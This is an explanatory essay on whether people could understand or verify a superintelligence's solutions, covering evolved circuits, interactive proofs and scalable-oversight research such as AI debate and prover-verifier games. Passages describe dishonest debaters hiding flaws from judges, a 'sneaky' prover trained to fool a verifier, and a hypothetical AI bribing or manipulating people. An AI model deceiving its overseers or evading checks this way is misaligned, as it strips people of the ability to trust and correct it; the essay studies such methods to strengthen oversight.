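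The question is hardest to answer for humans with their present brains but unlimited time, paper, and computers. They could reproduce any machine's reasoning, but to understand it they would have to divide it into parts small enough for a mind that holds about four things at once, and then see how the parts fit together. Scientists have done this for subjects from planetary orbits to the genetic code, which makes Deutsch's optimism reasonable for most explanations. Their success is weaker evidence that people can understand every explanation, because science textbooks contain the ones that people were able to find and teach.

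## Would a superintelligence's designs and plans be beyond us?

People came up with the explanations in science textbooks, but they might never have thought of the designs and plans that a superintelligence would produce. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we cannot foresee all the options it might use, usually because it is more intelligent than we are. For example, a weaker chess player cannot predict every move Deep Blue would make, because anyone who could do that could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. The weaker player may still understand a move after seeing it.

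In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts we do not know, and we would not recognise its solution as a solution even if we saw it beforehand.

### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Yudkowsky gives the example of an eleventh-century person who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a plan to run cold river water over surfaces indoors. But a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them unless someone ran the machine or explained it.

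In an air conditioner, a fluid goes round a closed loop. Indoors it evaporates, which takes heat from the air. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside, where it gives off heat and turns back into a liquid. A valve lowers the liquid's pressure, which cools it, and it returns indoors. The person looking at the sketch doesn't know that squeezing a gas heats it, that a liquid boils at a lower temperature at lower pressure, or that electricity can drive a motor. They see a pipe that leaves the house and comes back, and have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

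A teacher could have given the Persian philosopher and physician Avicenna, who died in 1037, the facts he lacked. People in hot countries already cooled water in porous jars, where some of it seeped out and evaporated, and anyone can feel a hand pump grow warm as it squeezes air. Avicenna could surely have learned the rest. He would then have passed the test for understanding, because he could have explained why the machine would stop cooling if someone removed the valve, or why it would cool less well on a very hot day.

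The example therefore shows only a lack of knowledge, not an inability to understand. Yudkowsky's definition covers only what we could recognise in advance. He treats as a separate, open question whether a machine might have methods it could not explain to us even afterwards, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

In practice, ignorance can matter as much as an inability to understand. A sixteenth-century general could probably learn how a nuclear bomb works from a patient teacher, but that ability would not help him in a war against a country that had one. Similarly, people who could understand a hostile machine's plan, given time and a good teacher, would be no safer if the machine carried it out before anyone taught them.

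### Why tic-tac-toe is different

Even a superintelligence couldn't surprise a competent tic-tac-toe player with a winning plan. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a person who knows the basic strategy can always get at least a draw.

That is true only while the players are limited to moves on the board. Yudkowsky imagines a program that switches its computer's transistors so that they work as a radio, connects to the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The program's options include anything it can do with electronics and money, as well as the moves on the nine squares that its opponent considered.

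Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* links strong uncontainability to "rich" domains such as human psychology, where more thought keeps leading to improvements and we probably do not know all the rules. Chemists, by contrast, know the rules of their subject well enough to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. So a machine might be strongly uncontainable in one domain but rarely surprise us in another.

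### Faster minds and better minds

How much teaching people would need depends partly on how the machine is superior. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better.

A machine that thought like a good engineer, but 10,000 times faster, would do 500 years of engineering in about 18 days. We might find the results as strange as Avicenna would have found the sketch. But every step would be a thought that some person could have had, so if the machine's only advantage were speed, we would lack only knowledge that we could be taught, given enough time.

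A quality superintelligence might have explanations that people could not grasp with their present brains, even with unlimited time and paper. But people could not tell from the finished design whether it came from such a mind or from one that was only faster than ours, because the faster mind could produce an equally baffling machine through five centuries' worth of ordinary thought. A fast mind might also use its extra time to build a better mind.

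Nobody has a quality superintelligence to examine, but engineers have studied strange machine-made designs for thirty years and have worked out how some of them function.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the tones, but the circuit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) was not allowed one. Thompson used a chip that software can rewire, and limited the circuit to 100 of its cells. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

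Thompson used a procedure modelled on natural selection:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a way to wire the cells.
2. Load each string onto the real chip, play the two tones, and score how much the average output differs between them.
3. Keep the best string, and produce 49 new ones by combining and randomly changing strings, with high scorers more likely to be parents.
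4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

The experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. The final circuit gave a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

Thompson's circuit needed only 32 cells. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. Its behaviour also changed with temperature, which he tested by putting a 60-watt bulb near the chip and opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

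Thompson explained that engineers do not build such circuits because designing one on paper would require solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon together. Instead, they divide a circuit into parts that they can understand separately, and limit how the parts affect one another. The evolutionary procedure does not need this division because it only measures results.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the circuit worked, in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. The slow tone consists of pulses lasting 500 millionths of a second, and the fast tone of pulses lasting 50 millionths. The circuit went completely still within 20 billionths of a second after a pulse began. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the circuit's output correctly showed whether the pulse had been long or short. Something in the chip must have kept a trace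 of the pulse's length while the researchers could detect no activity.

They probed signals inside the chip, monitored its power use, simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate components. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version worked. They then examined the first ancestor that had responded to the tones, and saw that after each pulse it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. This helped them explain most of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, one part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts convert the oscillation into a steady output. The apparently unconnected cells lie beside the path of these signals and affect their timing.

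Thompson and Layzell could not establish what determines which way the oscillation starts. They guessed that a tiny stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. If so, they lacked a fact about a piece of silicon, much as the person in the eleventh century lacked facts about gases, and better instruments might have supplied it. No other mind understood the circuit better, because the evolutionary procedure that produced it, like an endgame tablebase, contains no explanation of why its results work.

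The researchers' partial explanation of the circuit was already useful. Because every pulse resets the circuit to the same state, they could say that it was very unlikely to go wrong after a long period of normal operation. The brief tests during evolution could not have shown this.

Other evolved circuits were also hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jon Bird and Layzell evolved circuits to produce a regular oscillation and struggled to explain even those that followed the rules. One well-known circuit broke the rules. It produced no oscillation of its own, but acted as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. This is similar to Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe program, except that blind trial and error found the trick. As Yudkowsky points out, a system less capable than a person can still surprise people by searching where they don't look.

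Worryingly, two specialists could not fully explain the 32 cells of Thompson's circuit. People understand ordinary chips with billions of transistors only because engineers designed them in separate parts. If a superintelligence built something as large as those chips and as tangled as Thompson's circuit, an explanation might exist that no group of people could put together.

### Better detectors for gravitational waves

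A gravitational wave is a ripple in space and time, produced for example by two colliding black holes. The LIGO observatories detect one by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two arms four kilometres long, and comparing the light that returns. A passing wave slightly stretches one arm and shortens the other.

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better detector layouts. They estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. They began with a grid of many lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, each with adjustable settings. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so changing the settings also changes the layout. Even a three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings. Their program, Urania, ran about a thousand searches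 at once, adjusting the settings to make a simulated detector more sensitive and deleting parts that made no difference. This took roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time.

The search found more than fifty layouts that were more sensitive, in simulation, than the planned LIGO Voyager detector, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for the same purpose. The best layout for observing the aftermath of a collision between neutron stars was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times as much space (4.1³), so it should record about 69 times as many collisions.

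Krenn and colleagues then worked out why several of the layouts were so good. They removed more parts, shortened some of the light paths, and looked for familiar physics in what remained. Most of the layouts they examined send laser light into each arm separately instead of splitting one beam. A mirror can be placed where the two beams meet so that the laser light cancels at the output while the signals from the two arms add up.

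The layout for supernovae also contains ten-gram mirrors, which the pressure of the light can move. Their motion amplifies the signal about a thousand times and increases the noise only a little. To confirm this, the researchers ran the simulation again with infinitely heavy mirrors, and the amplification disappeared. Physicists already knew the effect as an optical spring, but nobody had used it in quite this way. This explanation does well on the test for understanding, because physicists can use it to predict a change that would make the design fail and can apply the idea elsewhere.

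The layout for neutron stars was the least intuitive of the three they explained in detail. They simplified it, which halved its sensitivity. A full explanation of the original layout would also have to cover the complications they removed, which may be many small improvements with no single idea behind them.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, and some of their oddities could be mistakes. The simplified layouts at first had far too much noise from heat, so the researchers had to readjust them. When Urania tested layouts at too few frequencies, it produced detectors that were very sensitive at those frequencies and barely sensitive at others.

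### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

Wireless chips contain metal structures that carry signals between parts of a circuit with as little loss as possible. Engineers usually choose these from a small set of standard shapes. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has developed a method that instead divides the available area into small square tiles and uses an algorithm to decide which tiles to fill with metal until the structure meets the specification. The group and its colleagues published a version that uses deep learning in *Nature Communications* in 2024. The resulting structures resemble QR codes. An 18-by-18 grid allows 2³²⁴, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷, patterns, so nobody could test them all.

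Engineers have used such structures in working amplifiers. But in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) acknowledge that few people have studied how the structures work, and that engineers have no established way to diagnose one that fails.

Zhou and Sengupta gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 a set of new patterns written out as text. Without a calculator or simulator, the model had to describe each pattern as a circuit of familiar components, such as capacitors and coils, and predict how the pattern would respond at frequencies from 20 to 100 gigahertz.

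The model identified the main connections correctly in all 22 patterns. On eight patterns that an algorithm had designed, its average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for giving the same standard answer every time. It predicted the general shape of the response well but placed the features at frequencies about 16% too low. It was worse at working out what a pattern was for. It misjudged the intended frequency of all five patterns designed for 40 gigahertz, though it got all three designed for 80 gigahertz roughly right.

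The researchers also asked it to repair seven patterns that had failed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles in each and see the results of five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. In one pattern, it found that a large piece of metal was connected only to the ground. It changed two tiles to join this metal to the signal's path so that the metal would act as an extra capacitor. It predicted that this would reduce the loss from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

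That repair is good evidence of a usable explanation, because the model's output described what one part of the pattern did and correctly predicted the effect of changing it. An engineer could check the same reasoning using textbook concepts. The overall success rate is harder to interpret, since Zhou and Sengupta did not compare it with that of a simple search allowed the same number of changes. They also did not test whether engineers could use the model's explanations to repair other patterns themselves. Still, these structures probably seemed incomprehensible partly because few people had tried to explain them.

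### What no mind can predict

A superintelligence could not make every plan that we might fear or hope for, because some outcomes are unpredictable for any mind. In Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, the reason is chaos. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

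e × 2^(t/d).

A superintelligence could not tell us whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon ten years from now, because small errors in measuring the weather grow too quickly. If errors in a forecast double every day, making the original measurements a thousand times more accurate gives only ten more days of useful forecasts, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Making them a million times more accurate gives twenty. Weather simulations now become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments and faster computers will extend that range, but quantum physics limits how exactly anyone can measure the air.

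A superintelligence could still predict a good deal about chaotic systems. Climate scientists can predict averages, such as that July in Paris will be warmer than January, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns we have missed. In some systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is plausible, but manipulation does not always require a long forecast. A good salesperson doesn't know what a customer will say in ten minutes, but adjusts to each answer. Physicists showed in 1990 that small, well-timed corrections can keep some chaotic systems in a regular pattern. A superintelligence might do something similar with people if it could keep watching and responding.

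Chaos rules out one kind of incomprehensible plan, in which a machine takes a trivial action today and events then unfold exactly as it calculated for years. A long-term plan has to allow for events that nobody can foresee. People may find such a plan easier to understand in outline, since its goal must stay the same while the details change.

Other problems remain hard for every computer, such as perfect play on ever larger chessboards. Yudkowsky describes the worst case as a single peak in a flat valley, where nothing shows a climber which way to go. Guessing a 128-bit encryption key seems to be like this. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years. Greater intelligence is of little use where there is no shortcut, though nobody has proved that there is none here,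 and a superintelligence might find it easier to bribe someone who has the key.

### Strange minds

These limits are the same for everyone, but the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect different things to be easy for machines than for us. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they conclude that we cannot rank all minds on one scale of intelligence. AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", combining superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make. KataGo, for example, beats professionals but can fall into a trap that amateurs see easily.

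If they are right, a machine may never be better than people at practically everything, as the usual definition of superintelligence requires. It might be brilliant at designing engines but poor at judging what a human engineer needs to be told. People could then fail to understand its engines because it explained them badly, and a different machine or a patient person might be able to explain them.

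Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss programs that recognise objects in photographs. Researchers can make such a program mistake a dog for a cat by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the programs were responding to real patterns that people cannot see, whereas critics had taken the mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing. Ilyas's team trained a new program on altered photographs whose labels looked wrong to any person, such as dogs labelled "cat", and it still recognised many ordinary photographs correctly.

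Machines can use regularities that our eyes miss, but this does not put those regularities beyond our understanding. We cannot see X-rays either, yet we understand them well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define strangeness by how little a mind resembles ours, and a mind could be very strange in this sense and still reach conclusions that it could teach us. But they are probably right that the stranger a mind is, the more easily we will misjudge what it is doing.

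### Where might such solutions exist?

The AI safety researcher David Manheim has asked whether any domain that matters to people allows solutions that a superintelligence could understand and we could not. He points out that in some domains the goal rules out such solutions. For example, people have to live in a city and find their way around it, so a city plan that made no sense to its residents would be a bad plan.

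Manheim contrasts two ways a machine might solve a problem that people have failed to solve. It might find a pattern, as AlphaGo seemed to do with move 37, or it might check every possibility, as programmers did for chess endgames. There are far too many possible viruses or microscopic machines to check them all, so a superintelligence would have to rely on patterns. By the argument from regularities, people might learn at least some of those patterns.

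Someone replied to Manheim that we could probably understand a cure for ageing if a machine taught us how it worked. He answered that this assumes the cure is something we could understand, because it might look less like engineering than like a random collection of actions that somehow works. His answer is fair, but it shows only that such a cure is conceivable.

Medicine seems the most likely place to find one. Natural selection produced the human body much as Thompson's procedure produced his circuit, by keeping whatever worked, and nothing forced it to keep the parts separate. Some organs, such as the heart and kidneys, do have distinct jobs that doctors understand well. But thousands of genes may each have a small effect on how a person ages, and the effect of one may depend on many others.

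Suppose a superintelligence treats ageing with 400 drugs and changes the doses every hour in response to blood tests. When doctors ask why it doubled one dose, it truthfully answers that 3,000 measurements each slightly favoured the change, and that no smaller group of them would have justified it. The doctors know every concept in this answer, but they could not work out the right dose for the next patient, whereas the machine could do so without testing every combination. If the answer could not be divided into parts that people can handle, it would be an explanation that humans, with their present brains, cannot use.

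The doctors could also ask for a simpler treatment. Perhaps twelve of the drugs, at fixed doses, would provide half the benefit and work in a way that a textbook could explain. Krenn and colleagues accepted a similar loss when they simplified their neutron star detector, which halved its sensitivity. That loss may be acceptable for a detector. But if the full treatment gave patients twenty more years of life and the simpler one gave ten, many patients would choose the one their doctors could not understand.

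## Can an answer be checked without being understood?

A clinical trial could show that a treatment works even if doctors cannot understand it. For some mathematical problems, checking an answer is far quicker and more certain than any clinical trial. In 2001 the company RSA Laboratories published RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. As far as anyone knows, nobody has found the primes. If a machine printed them, a laptop could confirm the answer by multiplying them in well under a second, regardless of how the machine had found them.

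NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved efficiently, but nobody has proved it.

A check can also establish a fact without giving what most people would count as the reason. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when you divide it by p. Dividing 2¹⁴, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. This calculation doesn't use the factors of 15, which are 3 and 5. A refined version, the Miller–Rabin test, quickly shows that RSA-2048 is not prime but gives no useful clue to its factors.

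### Questioning a stronger mind

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover about a claim. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie, while the verifier has little computing power but can make random choices. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with a very small probability.

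The best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if you can turn one into the other by moving the points while keeping the lines attached. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six lines, with two at each point, but they are different graphs. Nobody knows an efficient method that can always tell whether two graphs with thousands of points are the same. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by listing which points match, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would always show that two graphs differ.

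Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check this by asking questions:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts only if the prover is right every time.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the verifier chose. If they are the same, the renumbered copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an unlimited prover can only guess. A false claim survives all 20 rounds with probability

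(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million.

The verifier is now almost certain that the graphs differ, but she has not learned why. Each answer only gave the result of a coin toss she already knew. If someone moved one line in one of the graphs, she would have to start again, so she fails the test for understanding. But she does understand why the protocol works, so she can rely on a prover she has no reason to trust.

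### Proving who wins a game

Interactive proofs can settle much harder questions. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the calculation takes. It includes deciding who wins a game under perfect play if the number of moves has a similar limit. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs that an efficient verifier can check, is exactly PSPACE. He built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

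The method turns a claim into arithmetic. Suppose a prover claims that xy + 2z adds up to 11 over all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. The true total is 10. The verifier asks the prover to sum over y and z only, which leaves a formula in x, so the verifier doesn't have to add up all eight values. The correct formula is 2x + 4, which gives 4 when x is 0 and 6 when x is 1. To support the false total, the prover must send a formula whose two values add up to 11, such as 3x + 4.

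The verifier then picks a random number, say 5, and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there. The false formula gives 19 and the correct one gives 14, so the prover has to defend another false claim, this time about a sum over only y and z. The verifier would have missed the lie only if she had picked 0, where the two formulas agree. After two more rounds, she has a number for each variable and can calculate xy + 2z herself.

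With 100 variables, the full sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. Shamir showed how to express the question of who wins a game in a similar, more complicated form. A machine that had solved Go on a large board with a limit on the number of turns could therefore convince us that Black wins. The exchange would not teach us to play, because it consists of formulas evaluated at random numbers and contains no moves to copy.

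Two provers can establish even more if they cannot communicate, like suspects in separate rooms. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that MIP, the class of problems an efficient verifier can check this way, equals NEXP. Every "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long. The verifier asks one prover about several places in the proof and asks the other about one of those places. The second prover does not know what else she asked, so the two cannot adjust their answers to her questions without risking a contradiction. NEXP contains every EXPTIME problem, including who wins at chess on boards of any size with no limit on the number of moves.

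These theorems assume provers with unlimited computing power. A real machine could use Shamir's method to prove who wins at Go only if it could do the enormous calculation itself. AlphaZero plays extremely well but cannot do this, because it does not calculate who would win under perfect play.

### Questions without a formal statement

Most questions that people care about have no formal statement for a verifier to test. Doctors cannot formalize "Will this treatment do more good than harm?" because the answer depends on facts about the body and on what patients value. Even in mathematics, the Lean code for OpenAI's result about fluids did not match the proof in the paper. Sometimes a physical test is enough. A person in the eleventh century could have checked an air conditioner by running it, without knowing how it worked. But nobody can safely test a plan this way if the first trial could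 do irreversible harm.

Researchers who study how people could supervise more capable AI systems often assume that our true preferences are a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), they generally also assume that this function belongs to a known class of formal problems. The paper argues that research on supervision should focus on learning instead. A proof that a judge can supervise any machine solving PSPACE problems has limited use if nobody can show that "a good life" is such a problem.

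### Debate between machines

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that also works in ordinary language. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, each trying to win. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

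Suppose Alice gives the wrong total for the number of primes below a trillion. The judge asks her for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and checks that they add up to her original total. If they do, at least one must also be wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 40 divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and one test, and has learned almost nothing about how to count primes.

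In theory, debates of this kind can settle any PSPACE question if both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues give the example of Go, where a beginner cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good but can watch two copies of the program play on from it and count the score at the end. Debate requires an able opponent, since Alice may win with a bad move if Bob is weak. Shamir's method does not need one, because the verifier's random questions expose a lie.

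"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge. When the judge saw only six random pixels of each image, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing six pixels in all. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to a digit at the start, the six-pixel debate figure fell to 74.4%. The comparison with random pixels also slightly favors debate, because the judge had to choose between only two digits in a debate but among ten without one. And neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using words can lie about almost anything.

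Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that a lemma is wrong, and the argument narrows until the judge has only one short inference to check. A judge might get this right without knowing what all the terms mean, and would then know whether to accept the proof but not why the theorem is true. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* sets a higher goal for debate, that people rely on an answer only when a human has fully understood why it is correct. That would exclude any answer whose explanation humans cannot understand.

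A debate usually shows the judge more of the evidence than the graph protocol does, though the judge may still not understand that evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives an impossibility result for debates in which one side tries to keep private evidence from both the opponent and the judge.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, around 2020) reported a serious problem with debate. When people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was.

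For example, suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into two halves and says that neither contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, so he knows she is wrong. But to win he has to choose the half that contains the factor, then the correct half of that, and so on about a thousand times. If he could do this reliably, he could factor RSA-2048. Alice's lie can therefore survive when the range is divided, unlike the lie in the debate about counting primes.

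Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a sensible judge, who might learn that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. The physics debates worried them more, because the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks many related claims, each probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, and argues that each one supports the answer. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims of this kind are all true is only 1 in 1,024. So the argument almost certainly contains a mistake, even though each claim looks reasonable on its own.

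An honest debater cannot easily avoid long arguments. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had around 30 steps each when less than half of each had been written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to reach the right verdict. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify.

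*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest side can win with modest computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

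*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep debates short by changing Bob's job. Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and she scores if she is right. Suppose she makes 100 claims and one is false, but neither of them knows which. Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't gain from this, because whichever claim she picks, his estimate is probably off by only one percentage point.

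The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many claims slightly. To win, an honest Alice needs a "stable" argument, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug say it works, and the question is what most studies say. To overturn the majority, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. But in a mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. The method therefore works much better for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence than for long proofs.

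Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem in a later version of their paper. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers another protocol with a stronger kind of guarantee, that honesty is a debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does.

### What happens with real judges

These theorems assume judges who follow the rules, but people bring their own beliefs to a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one side, and then chose again. In some experiments, groups of judges took a weighted vote. The researchers also used weaker AI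 models as judges.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The debates helped people, but individual judges still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the general topic. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

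The single adviser was also at a disadvantage because it argued for the false statement as often as for the true one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier experiments comparing debate with a single adviser set up the adviser the same way. It adds that when the adviser was human, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

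*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. One model proposed its own solution, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict. In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. In one of those three pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself.

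In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judge also ran its own tests less often after receiving a critique, and accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pair. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But it makes sense that a good objection, such as an input that makes a program fail, would help a judge who tries it out much more than one who is only told about it.

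### Training a machine to be easy to check

Another approach is to train a machine to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be necessary. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It got better at finding the answers, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

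The researchers then added a verifier, a model trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover to play two roles. In its "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The researchers used the sneaky solutions to train the verifier in the next round, so the same tricks became less likely to work again.

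Over the rounds, people also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used no human judgements. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when the researchers trained it for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracy as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correct answers alone.

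Kim and Lee avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer in whatever way works best, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that is easy to check. In their test, which used smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single model that they trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had was right 22.3% of the time. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow. Still, the result suggests that a machine can produce an answer people can check without thinking in a way they can follow.

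Both studies used school problems that most adults could understand with a few more minutes, so they show how to get clearer writing from a machine, but not how to make ideas beyond human minds understandable. The training also needs problems with known answers, which are scarcest where people most need help. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a solution that people can check from an account of how the model reasoned, and write that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding.

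### Trusting a process that nobody can survey

Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right priority. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this because of the kind of being they are. His main examples are computer simulations, which take far more steps than anyone could follow. He nevertheless argued in 2009 that philosophers should stop treating human abilities as the measure of knowledge, because machines are now better authorities than we are on some questions.

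Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps, if they have good evidence that the simulation is reliable. That evidence can come from testing the code, comparing earlier results with measurements, and looking at how similar programs have performed. Critics can reply that this evidence shows that a process has worked but not when it will stop working, which is part of what understanding provides.

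People already depend on experts in much the same way. In 1985 John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. He concluded that it is often more rational to trust other people than to think for oneself. Barnes and Christiano, writing about debate, point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Anyone who accepted only answers with such an argument would have to reject much good medical advice.

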